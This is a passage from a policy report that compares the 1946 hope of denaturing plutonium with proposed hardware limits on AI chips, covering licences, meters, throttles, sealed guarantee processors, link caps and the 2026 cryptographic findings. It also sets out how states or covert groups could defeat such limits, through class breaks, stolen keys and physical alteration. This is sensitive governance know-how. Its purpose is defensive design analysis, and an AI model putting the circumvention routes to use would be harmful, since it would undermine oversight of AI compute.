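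Jones concludes that such a country could build reliable weapons of about 5 kilotons, each able to destroy about 40 per cent of the area that a 20-kiloton bomb would. He adds that Sweden and Pakistan once based weapons programmes on reactor-grade plutonium and that India may have used it in its arsenal. These cases show that governments took the option seriously, but not that it works well, because neither Sweden nor Pakistan went through with the plan and the Indian case is uncertain.

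Günter Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, made a bolder claim in a 2011 book. He relied on a different isotope, plutonium-238, which gives off intense heat. He argued that nuclear explosives become "technically impossible" when the plutonium contains more than a certain share of this isotope, and he believed that plutonium from ordinary power reactors already contained enough. Jones replies that Kessler considered only bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki and ignored improvements that the United States had adopted by the end of the 1940s. Since at least 1980, engineers have proposed fuels that would produce more plutonium-238, but nobody has put one into use.

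Kessler's argument, like the board's, shows at best that one kind of bomb won't work with the material. A government that wants a bomb can try another kind.

### What the inspectors exempt

The IAEA has had to turn this argument into a rule, exempting plutonium from safeguards (the inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion to weapons) only if more than 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238. CCNR explains that nearly pure plutonium-238 produces so much heat that a weapon made from it would not be stable. Plutonium from power reactors is far below that threshold, normally containing no more than a few per cent plutonium-238.

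The rule contains no exemption for plutonium-240, whatever its share, though some critics would like one. Pellaud argued that inspectors could relax their checks on plutonium with a high share of plutonium-240, and others have complained that the agency wastes effort on material that poses no risk. Heinonen reports that the agency consulted the states with nuclear weapons and decided against separate categories. Those states, which know the most about bombs, could have endorsed denatured plutonium as a category but did not. Heinonen takes the agency's decision as tacit acknowledgement that reactor-grade plutonium can be made into a weapon.

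Marsh and Stanford also agree that reactor-grade plutonium needs safeguards, though they think the danger is exaggerated. They would put the plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel under an international organisation, which is fairly close to what the board wanted in 1946.

### The reversal of 1976 and 1977

For thirty years American policy had not treated the plutonium in power-reactor fuel as an urgent danger. Engineers expected to reprocess spent fuel, dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium, and to use the plutonium as new fuel. Rossin recalls the conventional wisdom that nobody could make weapons from this plutonium, although weapon designers knew it was possible.

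By the mid-1970s, reprocessing plants were about to spread. Japan had bought one from France in 1971, France agreed in 1974 to sell one to Pakistan, and West Germany included one in a deal with Brazil in 1975. India had set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974. The Germans defended their sale to Brazil by arguing that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240, although American weapons had for years used plutonium with about three times that share.

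Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who advised the Department of Defense, led a research team at the firm Pan Heuristics. In September 1976 the team found two declassified memos from 1945 about what would happen if a Nagasaki bomb went off too early. One memo gave a minimum yield of about one kiloton. Government files therefore already contained evidence against relying on denatured plutonium when the board made its claim in the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

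According to Jones, who was on the team, the Energy Research and Development Administration (which then ran the weapons programme) first tried to make the information secret again. When that proved impossible, it decided to speak before Wohlstetter could publish. In November, Mark gave a series of briefings with Robert Selden of the Livermore weapons laboratory. On his last slide, Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious" and described a high share of plutonium-240 as "a complication, but not a preventative".

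Wohlstetter published his article in Foreign Policy that winter. As Rossin summarises it, a country could prepare every part of a bomb except the plutonium in advance, then take the plutonium from a reprocessing plant or a store and finish too quickly for diplomats to have useful warning. The twelve scientists had made a similar point about hidden enrichment plants in 1946, but reactor-grade plutonium needed no enrichment plant.

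The team also examined an arrangement much like the board's proposal, in which international centres would make plutonium fuel and supply it to nations. Jones reports that the danger remained, because one fresh load of such fuel for a single reactor can contain enough plutonium for more than a hundred weapons, and it lacks the intense radioactivity that protects spent fuel. Pan Heuristics therefore recommended keeping reprocessing plants and plutonium fuel out of countries without nuclear weapons.

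American policy changed within months. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* of 28 October, Ford (1976) said that plutonium from power plants, once separated, could also be used to make nuclear explosives. He said the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as necessary and inevitable, and asked other nations to stop exporting the technology for at least three years. The following April, Carter (1977) went further, deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and refusing federal support for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The government disclosed the 1962 test that July. According to Jones, the disclosure added to the pressure on West Germany and France, which never completed their sales to Brazil and Pakistan.

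Jones gives Pan Heuristics much of the credit, but India's explosion had already alarmed Washington, and Ford spoke before the November briefings. Election politics also played a part. According to a history published by PBS, Carter promised in a San Diego speech in September 1976 to stop Barnwell until it was needed and safe. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002) links his opposition to reprocessing to his wish to win over environmentalists. Rossin stresses that studies for both presidents found reprocessing would save little money, which made it easy to give up.

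Rossin thinks the decision was a mistake. In his view, Carter's advisers gave more weight to a theoretical possibility than to the practical reasons why weapon-makers avoid reactor-grade plutonium, and they closed only one route to a bomb when others were cheaper and easier to hide. Several countries kept reprocessing despite the American example. By 2018, according to Jones, the world had about 270 tonnes of separated plutonium, some of it in countries without nuclear weapons.

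The argument has reopened in Washington. In April 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank, urged the White House to endorse recycling spent fuel as national policy. According to Power Magazine, the group believes the old obstacles, including the risk of spreading weapons, have changed enough to justify the new policy.

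## How could a chip enforce a limit on its own use?

Unlike a denaturant, a usage limit needs a mechanism that can stop the chip. One option is an operating licence, a signed digital message that the chip must receive regularly to keep working. A holder who blocks these messages only makes the chip stop sooner. A remote off-switch, by contrast, would fail against an unwilling holder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the holder controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal.

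### How an operating licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the process in detail:

1. When the chip is switched on, its allowance, the amount of computing it may still do, is zero.
2. A circuit on the chip generates a fresh random number, and the chip's operator passes the number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a reply that is valid only for that number.
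4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuitry.
5. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls with each operation. At zero the chip stops, and it stays stopped until a new licence arrives.

The public key can check signatures, but only the secret key can make them, so someone who took the chip apart and read the public key could not use it to forge a licence. The random number prevents the holder from reusing a licence, because each licence is valid only for the number it was issued for. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

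The chip does not need an internet connection for this. An operator could carry the numbers and replies on a storage device, which is why the technique is often called offline licensing. If each licence lasted several days, work could also continue through a network failure. The drawback of long licences is that the authority cannot take back an allowance it has already granted.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could share the authority, with each chip requiring signatures from all or most of them. This would matter a good deal to a country that feared one rival could switch off its data centres.

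*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any system for limiting a chip's use into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence states how much the chip may do, the meter measures how much it has done, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

A meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, or data sent to memory or to other chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier and simpler design that counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them. Its sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such chips. Clock cycles are a crude measure, since a chip that is waiting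 for data uses up its allowance about as fast as one computing at full speed.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a design for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each licence carries a computing budget. As a safeguard, the chip also has a built-in ceiling that no licence can exceed, even if an authority signs one carelessly.

The throttle can slow the chip without shutting it down completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

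Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton worked out finer controls in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, running calculations from modern language models, and restricted different parts of its memory system. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced the chip's speed by up to 80 per cent. The four throttles they chose would need fewer than about 10,000 extra storage elements, a negligible addition to such a chip.

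The effect also depended on the task. A language model first processes the user's whole request and then writes its answer piece by piece. Shrinking the cache, a small, fast memory shared across the chip, slowed the first step by as much as 80 per cent and hardly affected the second. Lengthening the delay in reaching the cache did the reverse. A throttle can therefore slow one kind of work while largely sparing another, as a usage limit ideally would. But both steps are part of inference, and Ma and Forzani did not test whether a throttle could slow either training or inference while largely sparing the other.

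### Where to put the mechanism

The quickest option is to use features that chips already have. Petrie's 2024 design would add the licence check to the firmware, the low-level code that controls a device. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, checks at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can reject older versions. An update could add the licence check even to chips that customers have already bought, if Nvidia agreed to sign it. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

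The H100 also has counters for its arithmetic, memory use, communication and power, and a licence could set limits on their readings. Ansari considers this the cheapest form of metering and the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed the counters to help find faults and firmware can access them. It would suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies better than an agreement between rivals.

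A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Aarne and Petrie had in mind when they proposed an international body to certify chips. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass on their way in or out through the guarantee processor, which can count them, encrypt them, or block work that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and can disable the AI chip.

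The guarantee processor could accept new rules if enough of the agreed parties had signed them. The chip might also stop working unless its holder installed an update about every three months. The planners of 1946 had no equivalent, since their Authority could not have altered plutonium already in a foreign reactor. To reassure countries that feared a hidden off-switch or spying device, Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for outsiders to inspect.

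Passing everything through a second chip adds overhead. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory about 11 per cent. As a rough guide, they think developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent, and 5 per cent if regulations required it. By that standard, encrypting the links looks acceptable under regulation, but encrypting the memory traffic would need more efficient hardware or stronger political backing.

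Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block would run the licensing process independently and control a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. To use the chip without a licence, the holder would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that a block this small has enough room for defences against someone who measures its power use or disturbs its voltage. That doubt about the figure is fair, but the idea is probably still workable, since blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

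Getting manufacturers to redesign their chips is the harder problem, because thousands of extra blocks would complicate the layout and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. The blocks would also control only whether the chip may compute. Petrie leaves to future research licences that are limited to particular models or tasks.

| | Existing firmware and counters | Guarantee processor | Security blocks |
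|---|---|---|---|
| **Change needed** | New code | A second chip and a sealed enclosure | A redesigned AI chip |
| **Use on chips already sold** | Yes, if the manufacturer signs the update | Possibly, as an added part | No |
| **What it can measure** | Time, arithmetic, power and traffic | Data and instructions going in and out | Operations that pass through each block |
| **Main weakness** | Little protection against a hostile holder | One component to defeat | No check on the kind of work |

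### Limiting the links between chips

A usage limit could also let chips communicate quickly only in small groups. This would slow large training runs, in which chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. An H100's fastest links can carry about 900 gigabytes a second. Running a finished model would be affected much less, because it usually takes far fewer chips.

One version of this idea is the "fixed set", which O'Gara and colleagues trace to earlier work at RAND. The manufacturer would assemble a certain number of chips into a pod, where they could exchange data with each other at full speed but with anything outside only slowly. According to Ansari, a US Commerce Department request for comment led to discussion of a limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside the pod, roughly a nine-hundredth of the H100's top speed. Repairs are awkward because chips in large clusters fail fairly often,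 and the pod would have to accept replacements without letting the operator add extra chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Every chip would have its own cryptographic identity and would check another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. The authority could raise or lower the cap. A hospital might start with groups of eight chips and later get permission for groups of sixteen without new hardware.

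Encryption could enforce either arrangement. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure in which the operator declares which chips will communicate, and the guarantee processors send the list to the authority for approval. Each chip then encrypts the data it sends and shares the key only with chips on the approved list. An unapproved chip plugged into the same network could not read the data.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a basic set of rules that would always let a sufficiently small cluster of chips run, even after its licence had expired. This would protect ordinary users from an authority that withheld licences for political reasons. But the authority would give up some control, so it would have to be confident that small clusters were harmless.

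Limits on the speed of links between chips come closer than a usage meter to separating permitted from forbidden work, because large training runs depend on many chips working together. But the right limit is hard to choose. Ansari found no published analysis of what link speed would prevent leading-edge training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Training methods that need less communication between chips are also making any such limit less reliable.

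Several proposals would therefore combine mechanisms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a global "pause button" that combines operating licences, fixed sets and limits on total computation with chip tracking and export rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Five include restrictions on links, four include off-switches, three include licensing through firmware, and seven call for on-site inspectors. Most of these planners, like the board in 1946, do not want to rely on a built-in limit alone.

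### What a meter cannot tell

Suppose the chip authority supplies a country with 10,000 AI chips to run finished models for its public services, and forbids any training run of 10^26 FLOP or more. (An American executive order of 2023 used that figure as a threshold for reporting, until the government revoked the order in January 2025.) A chip that can reach 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak might average 4 × 10^14 in real work. There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so:

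- one chip does about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP a week;
- 10,000 chips do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week;
- 10,000 chips need about 41 weeks to do 10^26 FLOP.

The authority therefore issues each chip a weekly licence for 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. After 41 weeks, the meters show an accurate total of 10^26 FLOP. The total would be the same whether the chips had spent the whole time answering patients' questions or training the forbidden model, so the authority does not know what the country used them for.

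A smaller allowance would not solve this. If the authority cut it to a tenth, the forbidden run would take almost eight years, but the hospitals would also have only a tenth of the computing they needed. A lifetime cap just below 10^22 FLOP per chip would keep the 10,000 chips from ever reaching 10^26 together, but it would also shut down the public services after 41 weeks.

The meter still guarantees a minimum time, but how useful that is depends on the number of chips. A holder of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A holder of 100,000 would need about four weeks. A meter is therefore a good safeguard against small holders but not large ones. In terms of the board's 1946 safety rule, it limits quantity but does nothing comparable to denaturing.

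Asking the holder to declare how it uses the chips does not help much either. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference and 20 per cent for training, but uses all of it for one training run. With the 10,000 chips in the example above, the 2,000 declared for training would need about four years to reach the threshold, whereas all 10,000 would reach it in 41 weeks. The meters would give the same readings in both cases. The developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

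### Checking the work itself

To catch such a developer, the authority would have to know which computations contributed to the same model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of FLOPs each has done. When a chip sends results to another, it attaches its log, and the receiving chip adds any new entries to its own. The finished model then has a record of all the computation used to produce it.

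The log has to list each chip separately, because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but chip A would add B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log with separate entries for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

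The weak point is data from outside. A developer could stop a training run just below the limit, take out the partly trained model, and bring it back disguised as new training data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest either having an auditor inspect incoming data or making the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a developer could still reach 10^27, but it would take ten rounds and at least 30 months.

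Counting the FLOPs used for each model does not show what kind of work a chip is doing. The simplest way to find out is to keep detailed records for human auditors. But a developer would have to reveal valuable secrets to the auditors, and skilled engineers would need a lot of time to be sure that nothing in the records was disguised.

Software could instead classify the work from patterns in power use, memory and communication. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, a classifier would mislabel about 500 jobs a week in a data centre that runs 10,000. More importantly, the users in the test had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well classifiers detect training that people disguise as other work.

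A stricter method would require the developer to declare each calculation, either beforehand or as it happens. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declarations would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip. That adds up to roughly 60 terabytes a week for the 10,000 chips in the example, so the system would have to summarise the record as it went along.

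For public services that only run finished models, a list of approved programs may be more practical. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a particular model, together with its safeguards, as safe to run. A chip limited to signed models would only have to confirm that a program was on the list, rather than recognise every possible kind of forbidden training. This comes closest to what the board hoped denatured fuel would be, useful for its stated purpose and very little else.

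A country that accepted such chips could not use them to develop its own models, or to adapt an approved model without permission. The authority might also approve a model and later discover that it was dangerous, so Petrie and colleagues warn against approvals that nobody can withdraw.

Even a perfect list could not prevent all misuse, because a chip cannot detect its user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches computer systems for security flaws, which runs the same calculation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A usage limit can at best control which programs run, so the authority would need inspectors, informants or intelligence to learn what people did with the results.

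### How close the technology is

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness, as of April 2026. Inspections, export controls and cloud companies' usage records are already available. Checking a chip's location over the internet is a near-term possibility. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Built-in limits on a chip's links are speculative, as are systems that require several governments to jointly approve a training run. An international agreement would thus depend most on some of the least mature technology.

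Some of the parts needed to enforce such a limit are already on sale. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences that unlock functions in its processors. Nvidia's H100 offers attestation, a signed report that lets an outsider check which firmware the chip is running. In 2021 Nvidia also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics processors, a rare case of a company throttling one kind of work, although miners eventually bypassed the restriction.

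These products show that licences and throttles can work on ordinary customers. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the reward for cheating would be much greater. A company that tricked Intel's system would save some money, while a state that defeated a usage limit might gain a leading AI model. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) also warns that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

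Work published in 2026 has worked out some of the engineering but has not yet produced a complete device. Ma and Forzani tested their throttles in a detailed simulation, not on a physical chip, and *Resourced Authority* describes only a design. A FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in 2025 precisely measures a chip's power use. These measurements could help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but an authority would still need a secure way to stop it.

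CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure hardware. According to Ansari, CNAS also estimated in the same study that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies began in December 2026, the limits would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range by a different method. They allowed one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful in leading-edge work. That gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, or a date between 2030 and late 2034 for a project starting now. Both estimates are rough and assume that chip companies would cooperate from the start.

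Firmware licensing could arrive years earlier but would offer much less protection. CNAS recommends starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident so that inspectors can find signs of interference, and only later aiming for chips that resist tampering altogether. In the first stage, licences would be an extra precaution on exports that the government already planned to allow, in places where buyers might pass the chips on.

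## Could the holder of a chip remove the limit?

A country that accepted 10,000 limited chips for its public services would keep them in its own buildings, guarded by its own police. Its engineers could study the chips for years and ruin hundreds of them while learning how the limit worked. The chip authority would have to rely on the limit even though the chips were held by the party most interested in removing it.

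### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects a device's owner from thieves, spies and hackers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with a usage limit, the attacker may instead be the user. Ansari notes that Nvidia designed the H100's security features for cloud companies that rent the same hardware to several customers.

Governments are the hardest holders to guard against. A company that tampered with its chips would risk prosecution, and a covert group would risk a police raid, but a government controls the courts and the police. Petrie adds that a state may help design or manufacture the chips, may know of secret weaknesses in cryptography, and may already have the necessary experts and equipment.

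An inspector who found a laboratory that can examine and alter finished chips would have little evidence that a state was removing usage limits, because the semiconductor industry normally uses such laboratories to find out why chips fail. O'Gara and colleagues note that the same methods help attackers, and that some of the instruments are getting cheaper. By contrast, a secret enrichment plant, which a country would need to remove a nuclear denaturant, would have been a violation in itself under the 1946 plan.

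### Firms, covert groups and states

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by their resources:

- **Firms** want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded covert groups** could also attack the hardware, though only selected chips and not thousands at a time.
- **States** have specialised laboratories and could take a chip apart completely. They might also interfere with its design or manufacture.

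O'Gara and colleagues use a classification from CNAS that depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are anxious not to be caught. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they will spend even more and don't care who finds out.

Both classifications matter for a chip authority, because a state's resources change slowly while its attitude can change in a day. A government that wanted to keep receiving chips would have to cheat covertly. If it renounced the agreement, the same engineers could work openly on every chip it held.

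### What the security-block design claims

Petrie's proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip is the most detailed public attempt to deal with these attackers. Its main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it could tolerate the loss of a few. That scale seems about right, since 10,000 chips needed about 41 weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example.

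Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project outside government that has about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Petrie argues that such a project would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip, which reverses the defender's usual disadvantage of losing if a single attack succeeds. The parts of a modern chip are also too small for most common editing tools to handle.

Rough arithmetic supports the argument. If each of 10,000 chips had 10,000 blocks, the project would have 100 million blocks to alter. A single machine would need about 190 years at one minute per block, which is a very optimistic rate, and more than 11,000 years at one hour per block. It would not help much if the project had to defeat only a little over half of the blocks.

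Petrie does not discuss ordinary firms separately, but a design that could withstand a billion-dollar project would presumably withstand a company trying to save on licences. In Petrie's "ambitious" threat model, by contrast, a government openly tries to unlock its chips. Petrie lists countermeasures but does not estimate how long they would hold or how much a state would have to spend. The arithmetic still applies to a state that works on one block at a time, but not if it finds a way around all the blocks at once.

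There are no working prototypes of the security blocks or the sealed guarantee processor to attack, so the claims for both are based on reasoning about attacks that the designers thought of.

### Shared flaws and chip-by-chip defences

How far a breach spreads depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. Suppose a state laboratory could remove the limit from ten chips a day by physically altering them. It would need 1,000 days to do this for 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years, so many of the chips would be nearly obsolete by the time the laboratory finished.

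A flaw shared by all the chips is far more serious, because it allows what security engineers call a class break. Finding the flaw might take years and cost a fortune, but using it on each additional chip could cost almost nothing. The discovery could also spread to countries that would never have made it themselves, so every holder would in effect become as capable as the best attacker.

| What goes wrong | Chips affected | What could contain it |
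|---|---|---|
| Someone physically alters a finished chip | One at a time | Many separate blocks on each chip |
| Someone finds a flaw in the licensing software or circuits | Every chip with that version | Varied designs, and software updates where possible |
| Someone steals a signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | Different keys for different batches |
| Someone breaks the signature method | Every chip that relies on it | Several methods on each chip |
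| Someone hides a weakness in the design or at the factory | A whole production run | Audits of the design and of sample chips |

Ansari considers the hidden weakness the most serious threat from states, because even they would find it implausibly expensive to alter thousands of finished chips one by one. Petrie would have auditors check the final design, then take apart a sample of the manufactured chips and photograph their circuits. If the weakness was in the design, any sample would contain it, but the auditors would still have to recognise it among billions of transistors. O'Gara and colleagues observe that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for attackers to find the security features and for defenders to find what an attacker has hidden.

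Software updates would only partly fix a flaw that let holders remove the limit. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from running outdated software, so users would have to install the repair. This would protect chips on which the holder had not yet used the flaw. But a holder whose chips no longer needed a licence would have no reason to install it.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the damage from a successful attack. Manufacturers could vary important parts of the design, so that the attack worked on only a fraction of chips. They could also fix known flaws in each new generation, perhaps every two years, which would force attackers to start again. Neither measure would restore the limits on chips from which a country had already removed them, though those chips would gradually fall behind newer ones.

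The two nuclear materials differed in a similar way. Removing uranium-238 took the same work for every kilogram of fuel, whereas the knowledge of how to build a bomb despite plutonium-240 applied to any amount of plutonium. A usage limit that depended on a single shared secret or program would be more like the plutonium, because a method of defeating it on one chip could be reused on others.

### The record of commercial locks

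Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining is the closest commercial precedent for a usage limit on a powerful processor. In February 2021, the company introduced a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit on some of these cards. It extended the limiter to other models that year, but miners gradually recovered part of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they could recover all of it on most of the limited cards.

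The limiter slowed many miners for about a year, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. But it failed in the way that should most worry a chip authority, because one software release worked for every owner of an affected model, even those who knew little about chips.

Secure enclaves, which are areas inside a processor meant to protect programs and data even from the machine's owner, have a longer record. Intel began selling processors with its version, called SGX, in 2015. Ansari calls SGX's history cautionary and lists four flaws or families of flaws that researchers found in it. Intel issued fixes, but new flaws kept appearing, and the company later dropped SGX from its consumer processors while keeping it for servers. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in enclaves for smaller devices. Ansari reports that in one case automated tools independently found several weaknesses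 that experts had previously found only by hand.

Other locks have worked better. CNAS points out that iPhones use security features in their chips to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses similar features to check that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Companies rely on these locks every day, but they can tolerate an occasional failure if they repair the flaw before many customers exploit it. A chip authority has less room for error, because a single failure exploited by one government might defeat the purpose of the limit.

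The commercial record is hard to apply to a usage limit. Nvidia's limiter was a modest measure meant to steer cards towards gamers, and a purpose-built lock should be much stronger. But the people who defeated these protections were miners and academic researchers with tiny budgets by a state's standards. The record gives no failure rate for a well-designed usage limit, but it suggests that designers routinely miss flaws that outsiders later find.

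### Signature keys that nobody can replace

A chip can lose its protection even if nobody opens it. Petrie's main design checks operating licences with elliptic-curve signatures. The secret key is a very large number, and the public key is a point on a curve, calculated from that number. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work backwards from the point to the number. A large enough quantum computer could do this with a method known since 1994.

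Anyone who recovered the secret number could sign valid licences for every chip that contained the matching public key. The authority could not change the key on those chips, because Petrie would build it permanently into the circuitry to stop a holder from substituting another. The circuit that checks the signature would be permanent too. Firmware is easier to update but also easier to tamper with. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

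Until recently, the threat seemed to depend on quantum computers much larger than any that exist. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds*, a news report for The Record (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

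Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that this has left the public to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". Most of these clues point to elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from National Security Agency (NSA) guidance that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

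Garrett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *What do we do with keys?* by comparing the methods the agency still allows. The agency's guidance allows RSA with 2,048-bit keys, an older method, where old equipment requires it, but makes no such exception for 256-bit curves, which specialists had considered stronger. The makers of Chrome and Firefox have also begun to move away from one of these curves.

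According to *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier also thinks the guidance points to a break of elliptic-curve systems, but almost certainly not one that exposes systems in operation. Schneier later added that a reliable source had described one widely used 256-bit curve as broken. All this is inference or second-hand report. Petrie does not specify which curve the security blocks would use, and the NSA still accepts larger curves for now, so it is unclear whether the published design is affected.

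The episode matters for usage limits even if the weakness proves impractical to exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They can do this because most of the change is in software. Garrett notes that many security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and one of the suspect curves, so their owners have far less choice. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. This could easily be true of an AI chip with a fixed elliptic-curve key.

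### Newer signatures may age too

Chipmakers could use post-quantum signatures, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The security of ML-DSA, the main US standard for such signatures, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have had less time to look for attacks on lattice methods than on elliptic curves.

On 30 November 2026, two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic published separate results on lattices. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on certain problems involving structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. Against those standards, it would take vastly more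 computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

The result is important because, if designers enlarged the structured parts of these systems to make them safer, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in the standards. It also wants organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

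CIRG recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace any one method. A chip designer could follow the first recommendation, but the second is much harder to reconcile with a lock whose main strength is that nobody can change it.

Petrie anticipated part of this problem and proposed putting several kinds of security block on each chip. Some would use different public-key methods, ideally including several that resist quantum computers. If a designer divided 10,000 blocks equally among four methods, someone who broke one method could satisfy 2,500 blocks, but the other 7,500 would still stop the chip.

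Other blocks would not use public-key signatures. The authority could instead share a secret key with each block in advance and use AES-256, a standard cipher. These blocks would not depend on elliptic curves or lattices, but the chip would then contain secrets that an attacker might extract. Petrie would give each block a different secret, so that extracting one would not compromise the others.

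A third kind of block would need no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 random bits in each block and give the authority a copy. For each licence, the block would pick 50 of those bits at random, and the authority would have to supply them. Each licence would reveal a few more bits to the holder, so the protection would gradually weaken. Petrie calculates that after about 100 monthly or emergency licences over five years, the holder might know half the bits and would need roughly 33 million guesses to forge a licence. With an enforced delay of one second per guess, that would take about a year for each block.

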